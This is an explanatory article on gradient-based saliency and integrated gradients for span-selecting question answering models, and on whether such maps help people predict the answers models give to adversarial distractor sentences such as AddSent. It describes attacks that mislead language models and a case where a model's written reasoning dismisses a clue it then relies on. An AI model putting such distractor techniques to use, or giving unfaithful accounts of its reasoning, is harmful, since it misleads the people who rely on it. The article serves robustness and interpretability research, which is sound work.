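# Gradient-based saliency maps for question answering models, and whether people can use them to predict adversarial behaviour

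## Question answering over passages, and how an added sentence misleads it

In extractive question answering, a model answers a question by selecting a stretch of text from a given passage. Neural networks do this well, but their internal calculations are hard to interpret, so researchers have looked for ways to show people what a particular answer was based on. One common method is the saliency map, which highlights the words that mattered most to the model's answer. A gradient-based map highlights each word according to the gradient, which measures how sharply the model's output responds to small changes in its internal representation of that word.

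If a saliency map helps a person understand why a model answers as it does, that person should get better at predicting the model's answers. Ordinary questions test this poorly, because anyone who can find the right answer can guess that the model will find it too. Researchers have therefore used passages with an added sentence that misleads many models but few people.

### How a model selects its answer

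The standard collection of questions for this task is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *SQuAD* (2016). Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, wrote questions about them and highlighted the answers, producing 107,785 question-answer pairs. For example, one paragraph about the weather describes precipitation as falling under gravity. One of its questions is what causes precipitation to fall, and the gold answer, the one the dataset counts as correct, is "gravity".

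A model does not compose that answer. It picks two positions in the passage, a start and an end, and the text between them is the answer span. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced a widely used language model of the same name, gives a simple recipe. The model reads question and passage together as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers $T_i$ for each token $i$. Training on SQuAD adds two more lists, a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$. The start score of a token is the dot product $S \cdot T_i$ and its end score is $E \cdot T_i$. A softmax turns the start scores into probabilities,

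$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}},$$

and the same formula with $E$ gives the end probabilities. Training pushes up the probabilities of the gold start and the gold end. To answer a new question, the model adds the start score of token $i$ to the end score of token $j$, for every pair in which $j$ does not come before $i$, and outputs the pair with the highest sum.

Some invented numbers show what this means for the weather paragraph. Suppose "gravity" has a start score of 5 and an end score of 4, and "cloud", some sentences later, has an end score of 3. The span "gravity" scores 9, the long span from "gravity" to "cloud" scores 8, and the model answers "gravity". Now somebody appends a sentence containing a word with a start score of 6 and an end score of 5. That word scores 11 and becomes the answer, although the old sentence about gravity is still there and still true.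 (The new sentence can also shift the old scores, since the model computes each token's numbers from the whole text.)

SQuAD answers are scored by exact match and F1, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives credit only if the answer matches a gold answer word for word. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words, and is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the given answer's words that appear in the gold answer, and recall is the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the given answer. For example, Rajpurkar and colleagues report that one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer phrase is the gold answer, the shorter one has a precision of 2/2 and a recall of 2/4, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67, while its exact match is zero. If a question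 has several gold answers, the best match counts. The final score is the average over all questions, and papers usually report F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Every question in the original SQuAD has an answer somewhere in its paragraph, so a model only has to find the span that looks most related to the question and never has to check that the text supports it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) pointed out this problem in *Know What You Don't Know* and released SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these questions so that the paragraph always contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty that the paragraph mentions but does not name, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act appears nearby. On such questions, a model scores 1 for abstaining and 0 for anything else. The models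 of the time estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when it passed a threshold. The best of them scored 66.3 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 89.5 for people. The same design had scored 85.8 on the original dataset.

### AddSent

A year earlier, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had tested the same weakness by keeping the question answerable and adding a distractor sentence to the passage. The distractor resembles an answer to the question but leaves the correct answer unchanged. One of their examples of this procedure, called AddSent, uses the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

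1. The program alters the question's content words. It swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and swaps names and numbers for near neighbours in a space of word vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". The distractor will therefore be about something else, and cannot contradict the real answer.
2. The program invents a fake answer of the same type as the gold answer. Jia and Liang had fixed one fake answer by hand for each of 26 types, and the type here yields "Central Park".
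3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules join the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers independently repair the grammar, which can leave up to five versions. Three more throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that does answer the original question.

The surviving sentence goes at the end of the paragraph. When several versions survive, AddSent tries each on the model being tested and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, instead appends one surviving version at random, so every model gets the same text.

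Jia and Liang ran both on 1,000 SQuAD questions with sixteen published models. They also had three crowdworkers answer each question and used the majority answer.

| Average F1 | Original passages | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen models | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

People lose 13.1 points on AddSent, but this figure overstates how much the added sentences mislead them. AddSent reports the worst result over as many as five versions of a paragraph, and people make occasional mistakes on any text. If a panel of three made random mistakes on 3 percent of questions, five separate panels would produce at least one mistake on about 14 percent of them, even without a distractor. AddOneSent tests only one version, so the 3.4 points that people lose on it are a fairer measure. The errors on AddSent support this. When people who had been right on the original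 passage went wrong under AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence only 27.3 percent of the time, compared with 96.6 percent for the four models that Jia and Liang studied closely.

In a like-for-like comparison, an added sentence lowered the models' scores by about 29 points and people's by 3.4. Jia and Liang call this fault in the models overstability, meaning that they treated a sentence that shares words with the question as if it answered the question. One strong model, BiDAF Ensemble, was misled less often when the question shared a run of four words with the original paragraph. Such a run appeared in 41.5 percent of the questions where the added sentence did not mislead it, and in 21.0 percent of those where it did. Models were also misled less often on short questions, because changing one word of a short question leaves few words for the added sentence to share with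 it.

This gap between models and people makes the passages useful for testing explanations. Someone who understands nothing about the model can predict the gold answer every time. Scored by F1 against the model's answers, that person does about as well as the model does against the gold answer, roughly 75 on the original passages and roughly 36 under AddSent. To do better, the person has to foresee the model's mistakes. But a person who has worked out that the added sentence contains a fake answer can predict that answer every time and will often be right without a map. An experiment therefore needs a no-explanation condition, in which people make the same predictions without seeing a map.

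### Distracting text and current language models

The 2017 scores are out of date, since all sixteen models are older than BERT. Even then, training could weaken the attack, at least when the distractors at test time were of the same kind as those in training. Jia and Liang retrained the single-model version of BiDAF on raw AddSent sentences, and its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they changed the set of fake answers and moved the distractor to the front of the paragraph, the retrained model's score fell to 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore last sentences and a few familiar names. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019) argue more generally in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* that this kind of training does not carry over to patterns the model has rarely seen.

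A small project by Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, repeats the experiment with ELECTRA-base, a span-selecting model with 110 million parameters. Trained on SQuAD alone, the model scored 85.5 exact match on ordinary passages and 68.9 on AddSent. When the training data also included AddSent examples, it scored 90.0 and 88.4. The gap nearly closed, but the model was tested on the same style of distractor it was trained on, so the objection from 2017 still applies.

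Most question answering now uses large language models that write their answers instead of selecting a span. For these models, the closest recent counterpart to AddSent is *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026), a medical study. It added one sentence to the end of a patient's case history, written to suggest a particular wrong option without changing the right one. In one case the patient's aunt remarks that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers, and the model switches its answer from smudge cells to teardrop cells. The accuracy of nine open-weight models fell by between 19 and 32 points. Extended reasoning helped only partly, as Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode still fell from 77.5 to 57.0 percent. These are worst-case numbers, much as AddSent's were, because Hong and colleagues kept the candidate sentence that most misled a reference model. Distractors from an older medical benchmark,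 which were not selected this way, lowered the same nine models' accuracy by 7 to 13 points. The models are also fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

For stronger models, the damage depends heavily on the kind of text added. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on eleven benchmarks and found that a random irrelevant document lowered its average score by 9.0 percent, while a distractor written to resemble the question lowered it by 38.3 percent. The effect of these distractors varied widely across benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 87.3 to 37.4 on one multi-step question answering set but barely changed on a set of hard search questions. Distractors had a milder effect on logic puzzles. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most open-weight models stayed stable with 32 irrelevant rules mixed into a four-step deduction, and in *QMFOL*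 (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined less than most other models as the number of distractor rules grew.

How closely added text resembles the right passage seems to matter more than how much of it there is, though not always. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled very long inputs with passages that were on topic but did not contain the answer, and varied their share. The accuracy of three open models fell steeply as that share rose to 10 percent, and only slightly after that. Their explanation is that a model has a fixed amount of attention, the mechanism by which it weighs its input, and a few passages that look like the right one already take up most of it.

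*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses 144 questions whose answers change over time. GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8 percent when it saw only the correct evidence. Outdated documents lowered its score by 6.3 points, and a mixture that included fabricated documents, with the sources hidden, lowered it by 36.8. The larger drop is weaker evidence about AddSent than its size suggests, because AddSent sentences, unlike fabricated documents, never contradict the right answer. But Hu and colleagues also examined the failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with live web search, and there too the models failed mainly because conflicting text distracted them after they had found what they needed.

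Training on examples with irrelevant context still helps. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents cut the model's factual scores by 30 to 40 percent, and that this training reduced the loss to 10 percent. So the weakness that Jia and Liang exposed has become smaller in the best models but also less consistent, which if anything makes it harder for a person to predict when a model will be misled.

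### What it means to predict a model from an explanation

An explanation can be good in several senses, and much of the disagreement over saliency maps comes from mixing them up.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. In the parrot example, Hong and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning. It dismissed the parrot as a red herring, then used it as a clue anyway. When they blocked the model's attention to the sentence about the parrot, it gave the right answer. The dismissal was therefore plausible but unfaithful. A saliency map can fail in the same way, by highlighting the words a sensible reader would use while the model's answer depends on other words.

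Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. Experiments usually measure how much the explanation improves these predictions compared with having no explanation. Even a perfectly faithful map may not help, because it may be too cluttered to use. A plausible map may make predictions worse if it strengthens belief bias, here the habit of guessing the correct answer instead of the model's.

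In forward prediction, one of two versions of the prediction task, a person guesses the model's answer to an input while seeing the explanation for that same input. Another of Jia and Liang's examples uses a paragraph about Super Bowl quarterbacks and a question asking who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. BiDAF Ensemble correctly answered "John Elway", but it answered "Jeff Dean" when the distractor sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added to the end of the paragraph. In a forward test, the person sees the altered paragraph and a map of the model's behaviour on it. If the highlighting clusters in the last sentence, "Jeff Dean" is a reasonable guess. That guess may not take much understanding, since the map can come close to showing the answer.

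In counterfactual prediction, a person uses the explanation for a model's answer to one input to predict its answer to a changed input. Here the person sees a saliency map only for the original paragraph, on which the model answered "John Elway", and has to predict the model's answer after the sentence about Jeff Dean is added. Suppose the map highlights "quarterback" and "Super Bowl" strongly and "38" barely at all. A careful reader might infer that the model gives the number little weight, and that a sentence about another quarterback in another bowl could mislead it. This inference is sound only if the map also shows something about how the model will treat text it has not yet processed.

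## How gradient saliency and integrated gradients score each word

What people can infer about new text from a saliency map depends on what its scores measure. The two most common kinds of map, gradient saliency and integrated gradients (IG), both use the gradient to give each token an attribution, a score for how much the token contributed to the output. Gradient saliency uses the gradient at the actual input only, while IG averages the gradient over a series of inputs from an uninformative reference input to the actual one.

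### From an answer to a highlighted passage

A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. Changing one of these numbers slightly changes the model's start and end scores slightly. The gradient gives the rate at which a chosen output changes as each number in each embedding changes. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of these rates in a single backward pass through the model, which takes little compute. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, timed one example at 0.027 seconds for the backward pass and 0.069 seconds for the forward pass that produces the prediction.

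A span model has many outputs, so whoever makes the map has to choose which one to explain. Two options are the start score of the token where the model's answer begins and the end score of the token where it stops. These can produce different maps for the same answer. For instance, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) explain BERT's start and end predictions on SQuAD separately in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*.

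The loss that training minimises is the negative log probability of the correct answer's start plus that of its end, so one gradient covers both. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) describes a free toolkit that takes the gradient of this loss, with the model's own answer in place of the gold answer. The substitution matters most when the model is wrong. If an added sentence misleads a model into answering "Jeff Dean" instead of "John Elway", the loss on "Jeff Dean" yields a map of what led to the mistake, rather than a map for "John Elway", which the model never gave as its answer.

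The loss also brings in the competition between candidate answers, which a single score leaves out. Since the start probabilities come from a softmax, the gradient of the start part of the loss is

$$\nabla(-\log P_i) = \sum_j P_j \nabla s_j - \nabla s_i,$$

where $s_j$ is the start score of token $j$ and $i$ is the token where the model's answer starts. Take just two candidates, "gravity" with a start score of 5 and a distractor word with a start score of 6. Their probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73, the model picks the distractor word, and the formula reduces to $0.27 \times (\nabla s_{\text{gravity}} - \nabla s_{\text{distractor}})$. A question word that raises both scores equally drops out of this map, although it would stand out in a map of either score alone. A map of the loss therefore shows what separates the model's answer from its rivals, and a map of the score shows what the answer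 depends on at all. The multiplier, 0.27 here, also shrinks as the model becomes more confident, so a very confident answer has a gradient close to zero for every word.

For a model that writes its answer, the closest equivalent of a start score is the score of the next token. Liu and colleagues also explain quantities that aren't tied to a particular token, such as how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are.

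The gradient of any output with respect to one token's embedding is a list of numbers as long as the embedding, but a saliency map needs one number per token. Wallace and colleagues use the norm of the list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Liu and colleagues explain that if an embedding can move a small distance $\varepsilon$ in any direction, the most it can change the output is about $\varepsilon$ times the norm. However, the direction that changes the output most may not lead close to another word's embedding. The norm is also never negative, so the map cannot distinguish words that support the answer from words that count against it.

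The usual alternative is to multiply the gradient by the embedding, number by number, and add up the results. This product estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, and it can be positive or negative. If the gradient is of the loss, the signs flip, because a lower loss means a more probable answer. The product can disagree completely with the gradient's norm. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and a token's gradient were (3, −4). The norm is 5 whatever the embedding is. The product is 6 − 4 = 2 for an embedding of (2, 1), but 12 − 12 = 0 for an embedding of (4, 3). A token with the second embedding could have the highest score in the norm map and a score of zero in the product map, for the same model and the same answer.

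Once the tokens have scores, some maps shade each token by its score, with one colour for positive and another for negative. Others mark a fixed share of the tokens. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023), for example, prints the top 20 percent in bold. A fixed share always marks something, even when every score is tiny. A map can also mark only part of a word, as in a film review from the same paper where IG marks the "gr" of "greasiest".

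The best of these maps are easy to read. For example, Wallace and colleagues had BERT fill in the missing word in a sentence about someone who rushed to the emergency room to see "her patient". BERT's top guess was "nurse", and the gradient map highlighted "her" and "emergency". They write that their toolkit can also be used to expose a SQuAD model's reliance on words that the question and passage share, the weakness that AddSent exploits.

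### Where a plain gradient misses an influential word

A gradient describes what happens very close to the actual input. If the output has already levelled off there, the gradient is zero, however much the input did to bring the output to that level. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

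ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and gradient saliency scores $x$ as having no influence, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. Multiplying the gradient by the input does not help, since 2 × 0 is still 0.

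In a passage, this could happen when several clues point to the same answer. Once two of them have raised the probability of "gravity" close to 1, a small change to any one clue barely affects it, so all the clues can get low scores.

IG, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in the same paper, deals with this by looking at the whole climb. It draws a straight line from the reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, averages the gradient along the line, and multiplies the average by the distance that each input travelled:

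$$\mathrm{IG}_i = d_i \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha, \qquad d_i = x_i - x'_i.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the line covered, from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the actual input. The distance for input $i$ is $d_i$, and $g_i(\alpha)$ is the gradient of the explained output $F$ with respect to that input at point $\alpha$ on the line. In the example with $x' = 0$, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so IG gives $x$ a score of 1.

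A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx \frac{d_i}{m} \left[ g_i\left(\tfrac{1}{m}\right) + g_i\left(\tfrac{2}{m}\right) + \dots + g_i(1) \right].$$

Each point requires one gradient calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5 percent, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. A smoother example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, shows how the number of points affects the result. It uses $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, with a reference input of 0. The output rises by 0.993, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. One point gives 0.034, the same as gradient times input. Five points give 0.58, 20 give 0.87, and 50 give 0.94, which is within 5 percent of the right value.

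The right value is known because IG has a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. To see why, let $h(\alpha)$ be the output at position $\alpha$ on the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the sum over all inputs of $x_i - x'_i$ times the gradient for that input. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions, which must therefore equal $h(1) - h(0)$, or $F(x) - F(x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the computed sum of the attributions with $F(x) - F(x')$ and adding points if they differ.

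For text, the inputs $x_i$ are the individual numbers in the embeddings, and researchers usually sum the attributions within each token, which preserves completeness. If the start score of "gravity" is 5 on the actual text and 1 on the reference input, the token attributions add up to exactly 4, for example 2.5 for "under", 2 for "causes" and −0.5 for all the other tokens combined. Wallace and colleagues instead apply the norm to IG as well, which removes the signs and means the token scores no longer generally add up to the difference in start score. The numbers in two maps labelled "integrated gradients" can therefore mean different things.

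### What the axioms establish

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG mainly by listing properties that any sensible method should have and looking for a method that had them. They did this because they could think of no experiment that would separate the method's errors from the model's errors or the effects of unfamiliar input. When a map looks wrong, the fault may lie with the model or the method. If deleting the highlighted parts lowers the score, the cause may simply be that the altered input is unlike any the model has processed before.

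Sensitivity requires that if the actual and reference inputs differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Gradient saliency fails this requirement, as the example at $x = 2$ shows. Sensitivity also requires that a feature gets zero attribution if the output never depends on it.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. Plain gradients and IG satisfy this requirement, but DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not. These two older methods use special rules to pass the output back through the layers.

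Linearity concerns models whose output is a weighted sum of other outputs, and it requires the attributions to be the same weighted sum. This is directly useful for span models. BERT ranks a span by its start score plus its end score, so the IG attributions for the span are the start attributions plus the end attributions. (If the map maker takes norms, this no longer holds.)

Symmetry applies to two input features that can be swapped without ever changing the function's output. If they have the same value as each other in the actual input, and also in the reference input, they must get equal attributions.

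The 2017 paper also claimed that IG is the only method with all these properties. It cited a 2004 economics theorem about sharing the cost of a joint project, and stated that only path methods, which add up gradients along some route between the two inputs, satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the zero requirement for irrelevant features. It then stated that the straight line, which IG uses, is the only route that respects symmetry.

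Both steps had gaps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the economic theorem does not carry over. It assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody's share is negative, but a neural network's output can rise or fall with any input. Without those assumptions, routes that overshoot and double back also pass the test, and they can give a negative attribution to an input that never lowers the output. Lundstrom and colleagues closed the gap with an extra axiom that forbids this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, addressed an earlier objection to the symmetry step, that a route can run straight wherever symmetry applies and bend everywhere else. They required that changing units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, not change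 the attributions. With this requirement, IG is the only method that qualifies among those that follow a single route without doubling back. They also proved three other results of this kind from different sets of axioms.

The uniqueness of IG now has sound proofs, but Sarpong and Commey point out that all the known characterisations fix the class of attribution methods in advance. Their further claim that each one also fixes the path is overstated, since three of the four results by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume no path. All four assume that a method compares the input with one reference input and returns one number for each feature. The theorems leave the choice of reference input open, and they cannot show that one number per feature is a good way to describe a model. This second gap is serious for question answering, because a model has to relate the words of the question to the words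 of the passage.

### Words that matter only together

Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and IG scores the input (1, 3) against the reference input (0, 0). Along the straight line between these points, $x_1$ is the smaller number, as at (0.5, 1.5). Only $x_1$ affects the output along this line, so IG gives it the full output change of 1 and gives $x_2$ a score of 0.

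The Shapley-Shubik method, also from the economics of cost sharing, switches the inputs from their reference values to their actual values one at a time and averages the credit each input gets over every possible order. If $x_1$ is switched first, the output stays at $\min(1, 0) = 0$, and $x_2$ then gets credit for the rise to 1. If $x_2$ is switched first, $x_1$ gets the credit. The average is 0.5 for each input. Sundararajan and colleagues use this example and say that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective. Their practical objection to Shapley-Shubik is that it takes too much computation, since the number of orders grows very quickly as inputs are added.

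The example also shows how easily a reader could misinterpret a zero from IG. The zero means that $x_2$ was in surplus along the line, but removing $x_2$ would still cut the output from 1 to 0, just as removing $x_1$ would. A reader who takes the zero to mean that $x_2$ is dispensable will predict the wrong output.

A product is closer to what a question answering model has to do. Let the number $q$ stand for a word in the question and $p$ for a matching word in the passage, and let the answer's score be $q \times p$. Both numbers are 0 in the reference input and 1 in the actual input, so the score rises from 0 to 1. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line between the two inputs, both numbers equal $\alpha$. The gradient for $q$ is $p$, which equals $\alpha$, so it averages 0.5 along the line, and so does the gradient for $p$. IG gives each word 0.5, and the total is 1, as completeness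 requires. The plain gradient at the actual input gives each word 1.

A cruder model scores the average of the two, $(q + p)/2$. It does no matching, and each word adds half a point on its own. IG again gives each word 0.5, so its maps for the two models are identical. Plain gradients give each word 0.5 in this model and 1 in the other, but those maps also look identical once a display has rescaled the colours.

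The two models still behave differently when the text changes. If an editor replaces the passage word with an unrelated one, making $p$ equal 0, the matching model's score falls to 0 but the cruder model's falls only to 0.5. Someone predicting the effect of that edit needs to know which model this is, and neither map shows this. Completeness does not help, because it constrains only the sum of the scores, not how the words combine. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs. Pairwise attributions, which score a question word and a passage word together, are meant to supply this information.

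### Choosing a reference input for text

The product example also shows how much the attributions depend on the reference input. Sarpong and Commey work through the same function with one input already at 1 in the reference input. For words, this is like keeping the question word in the reference input and blanking out only the passage word. The question word is then the same in the reference and actual inputs, so its attribution is 0, and the passage word gets the full 1 point. Neither result is an error, because IG divides the credit for having both words together when both are blanked out, but measures what the passage word adds when the question word is kept.

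The reverse arrangement, an empty question with the passage kept, is useful for finding which question words the model used. Its attributions add up to the difference between the score with the question and the score without it. But every passage token is the same in both inputs, so $x_i - x'_i$ is zero and the whole passage gets zero attribution, including any distractor sentence. Checking whether the model used the distractor requires a reference input that changes the passage.

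If both parts are removed, the reference input has to represent an absence of text. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture. They want a reference input to carry no signal of its own and to get a score near zero from the model. For text, they use embeddings made entirely of zeros. They admit that no word has such an embedding, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. Wallace and colleagues also use zeros.

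Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, follow another common practice and use the padding token, the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. Enguehard objects that the padding embedding was never trained to be neutral, so it may lie close to some words and far from others. He prefers the mask token, which replaces words that BERT has to guess during training. Because it has replaced every kind of word, it should lie about equally close to all of them. Sinha Roy and Kundu also prefer the mask token, but they suspect the padding embedding is unsuitable because training does alter it. To check the near-zero requirement, they measured their model's output, which was 0.07 on an input of 100 mask tokens and 1.12 on 100 padding tokens.

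BERT's training masks only a small share of a text at a time, so a question and passage made entirely of mask tokens are unlike anything the model has learned from. The problem is smaller for the text diffusion model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which learns to predict masked tokens at every position and so sees plenty of missing text in training.

Most current language models are autoregressive. They write from left to right, one token at a time, and have no trained mask. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest starting from zeros or padding for these models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* rejects both because such a model never learned to treat either as missing information. That leaves IG without an obvious starting point for the models people now use most.

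### Paths that stay closer to real words

Even with a good reference input, the points along the line are a problem for text, because a point halfway between the embedding of a mask and the embedding of "gravity" doesn't correspond to any word. The model never received such input in training, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it processes text. This is less of a problem for images, where the point halfway between a black picture and a photograph is a dim photograph.

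Sanyal and Ren's Discretized IG bends the path so that it passes close to real words. At each step, it chooses a neighbour from the vocabulary words nearest the current one. The path's next point is that neighbour, adjusted so that every number lies between the values for the original word and the reference input, because the sum that approximates the integral needs a path along which each number moves in only one direction. Suppose that the original word is (4, 2), the reference input is (0, 0), and the chosen neighbour is (3, 2.5). The 3 can stay, but the 2.5 lies outside the range from 0 to 2. With four steps, the procedure replaces it with a value a quarter of the way from 2 to 0, which is 1.5. The path goes through (3, 1.5), and the search continues from the unadjusted neighbour, (3, 2.5).

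Discretized IG brings the path nearer to real words, but makes the calculation less exact. In BERT trained to judge film reviews, the average distance from a point on the path to the nearest word fell from 0.302 to 0.173. Extra points in ordinary IG divide the same line more finely, but in Discretized IG they make the path longer and the error larger, so Sanyal and Ren insert midpoints between the existing points instead.

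Sinha Roy and Kundu found that the intermediate points in Discretized IG can still bunch together or stray from the straight line. Their Uniform Discretized IG places evenly spaced points on the line and then looks for a word near each one. On 950 SQuAD questions, its attributions for the start token missed the total that completeness requires by a median of 19 percent, compared with 37 percent for Discretized IG. The 19 percent error is still nearly four times the 5 percent that Sundararajan and colleagues regarded as acceptable.

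Enguehard doubts that the distance to real words is the main problem. With the mask as the reference input for both methods, plain IG mostly did better than Discretized IG in tests that delete the highlighted words. He thinks the problem is that IG moves all the words at once. Partway along the line, every word is a mix of itself and the mask, so the sentence may mean something else or nothing. His Sequential IG therefore moves one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding, while the other words keep their real embeddings.

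For each word, the attributions now add up to the difference between the output on the full text and the output with that one word masked. In the product example, each word gets 1 because masking either one reduces the output to 0. The two attributions therefore add up to 2, although the output is only 1, so completeness no longer holds for the text as a whole. Enguehard then rescales the scores within each text, which makes the matching model and the cruder one look the same again.

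If a word's total equals the drop in output when a mask replaces it, as his equation states, one could find that total by masking the word and running the model once more, without gradients. Sequential IG instead follows a separate path for every word. With 50 points per path, a passage of 150 tokens needs 7,500 gradient calculations, and Enguehard reports about five days of computing for 2,000 film reviews with BERT.

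Liu and colleagues report a more specific fault in IG for larger models that write text. They asked which words led LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small open model, to complete a description of a person with "liberal". The plain gradient highlighted "Columbia", while IG with zeros as the reference input put much of its weight on the opening words of the text. The gradients at points near the reference input were very large and concentrated on the earliest positions. The researchers attribute this to the attention sink, a known quirk of these models in which the first few tokens attract attention whatever they contain. Further along the line, the highest scores often went to function words such as "and". Because IG averages over all the points, the large gradients from nearly empty inputs outweighed those from inputs that resembled the real text. IG also took about 20 times as much computation as a single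 gradient.

This is one example with one reference input, and IG had the best score in one of twelve settings in Liu and colleagues' deletion tests on six models. But the mechanism they describe would affect any long prompt when IG starts from zeros, so a distractor sentence at the end of a passage would tend to look less important than it was.

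## Researchers using attributions to foresee which attacks succeed

One way to test an attribution is to change the words it scores. Changing a question word with a high score should often change the model's answer, while changing one with a score near zero usually should not. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) applied IG to the words of questions, looked for scores that made no sense to a human reader, and used them to work out which changes would make a model fail. Two of the four researchers, Taly and Sundararajan, had helped invent IG the year before.

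They worked with three systems that are now outdated. An image model answered questions about photographs by choosing from 3,000 common answers, and got 61.1 percent right. Neural Programmer answered questions about Wikipedia tables and got 33.5 percent right, while the systems compared in *ProgramTab* (2026) reach at least 69 percent on the same dataset. The passage model selected answer spans on SQuAD. *QANet* (2018), which introduced the model, reports 84.6 F1 on ordinary passages and 45.2 under AddSent. The AddSent score is higher than those of fourteen of Jia and Liang's sixteen models.

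### Scoring only the question

Mudrakarta and colleagues used a question made only of padding as the reference input and left the photograph, table or passage unchanged. The scores therefore divide up only what the question added to the probability of the model's answer. For the image model, they excluded every question whose top answer stayed the same when the question was removed, since there is little for IG to attribute in those cases.

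The model correctly answered "very" when asked "How symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" about a photograph of a brick building. IG gave high scores to only a few words, among them "how" and "bricks". This suggested that the answer would stay the same if the other words changed, which is a simple counterfactual prediction. The model still answered "very" when the researchers asked how spherical the bricks were and how fast the bricks were speaking.

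They applied the idea on a larger scale by replacing the subject of each question with a noun that consistently got low scores, so that "What is the man doing?" became "What is the tweet doing?" The model gave the same answer to 75.6 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. The model retained 44.3 percent of its accuracy even with empty questions, so many of its answers would have stayed the same however the question was changed.

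### The overstability test

Mudrakarta and colleagues tested how far the overstability that Jia and Liang had found with passages extends to questions. They ranked every word in the vocabulary by how often it was among the most attributed words in a question. Then they deleted all but the top-ranked words from every question and measured the model's accuracy. With a short list of top-ranked words, "How many players scored more than 10 goals?" shrinks to "How many". They repeated the measurement with longer lists, up to 5,305 words for the image model.

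The image model kept more than half of its original accuracy when every word except "color" was removed from the questions. Most of this accuracy came from the photograph, since most questions do not contain "color" and so became empty, and the model kept 44.3 percent of its original accuracy when all questions were empty. The next words on the list were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". The researchers suspect that the model uses such words to determine which type of answer to give, and then picks a likely answer of that type based on the photograph.

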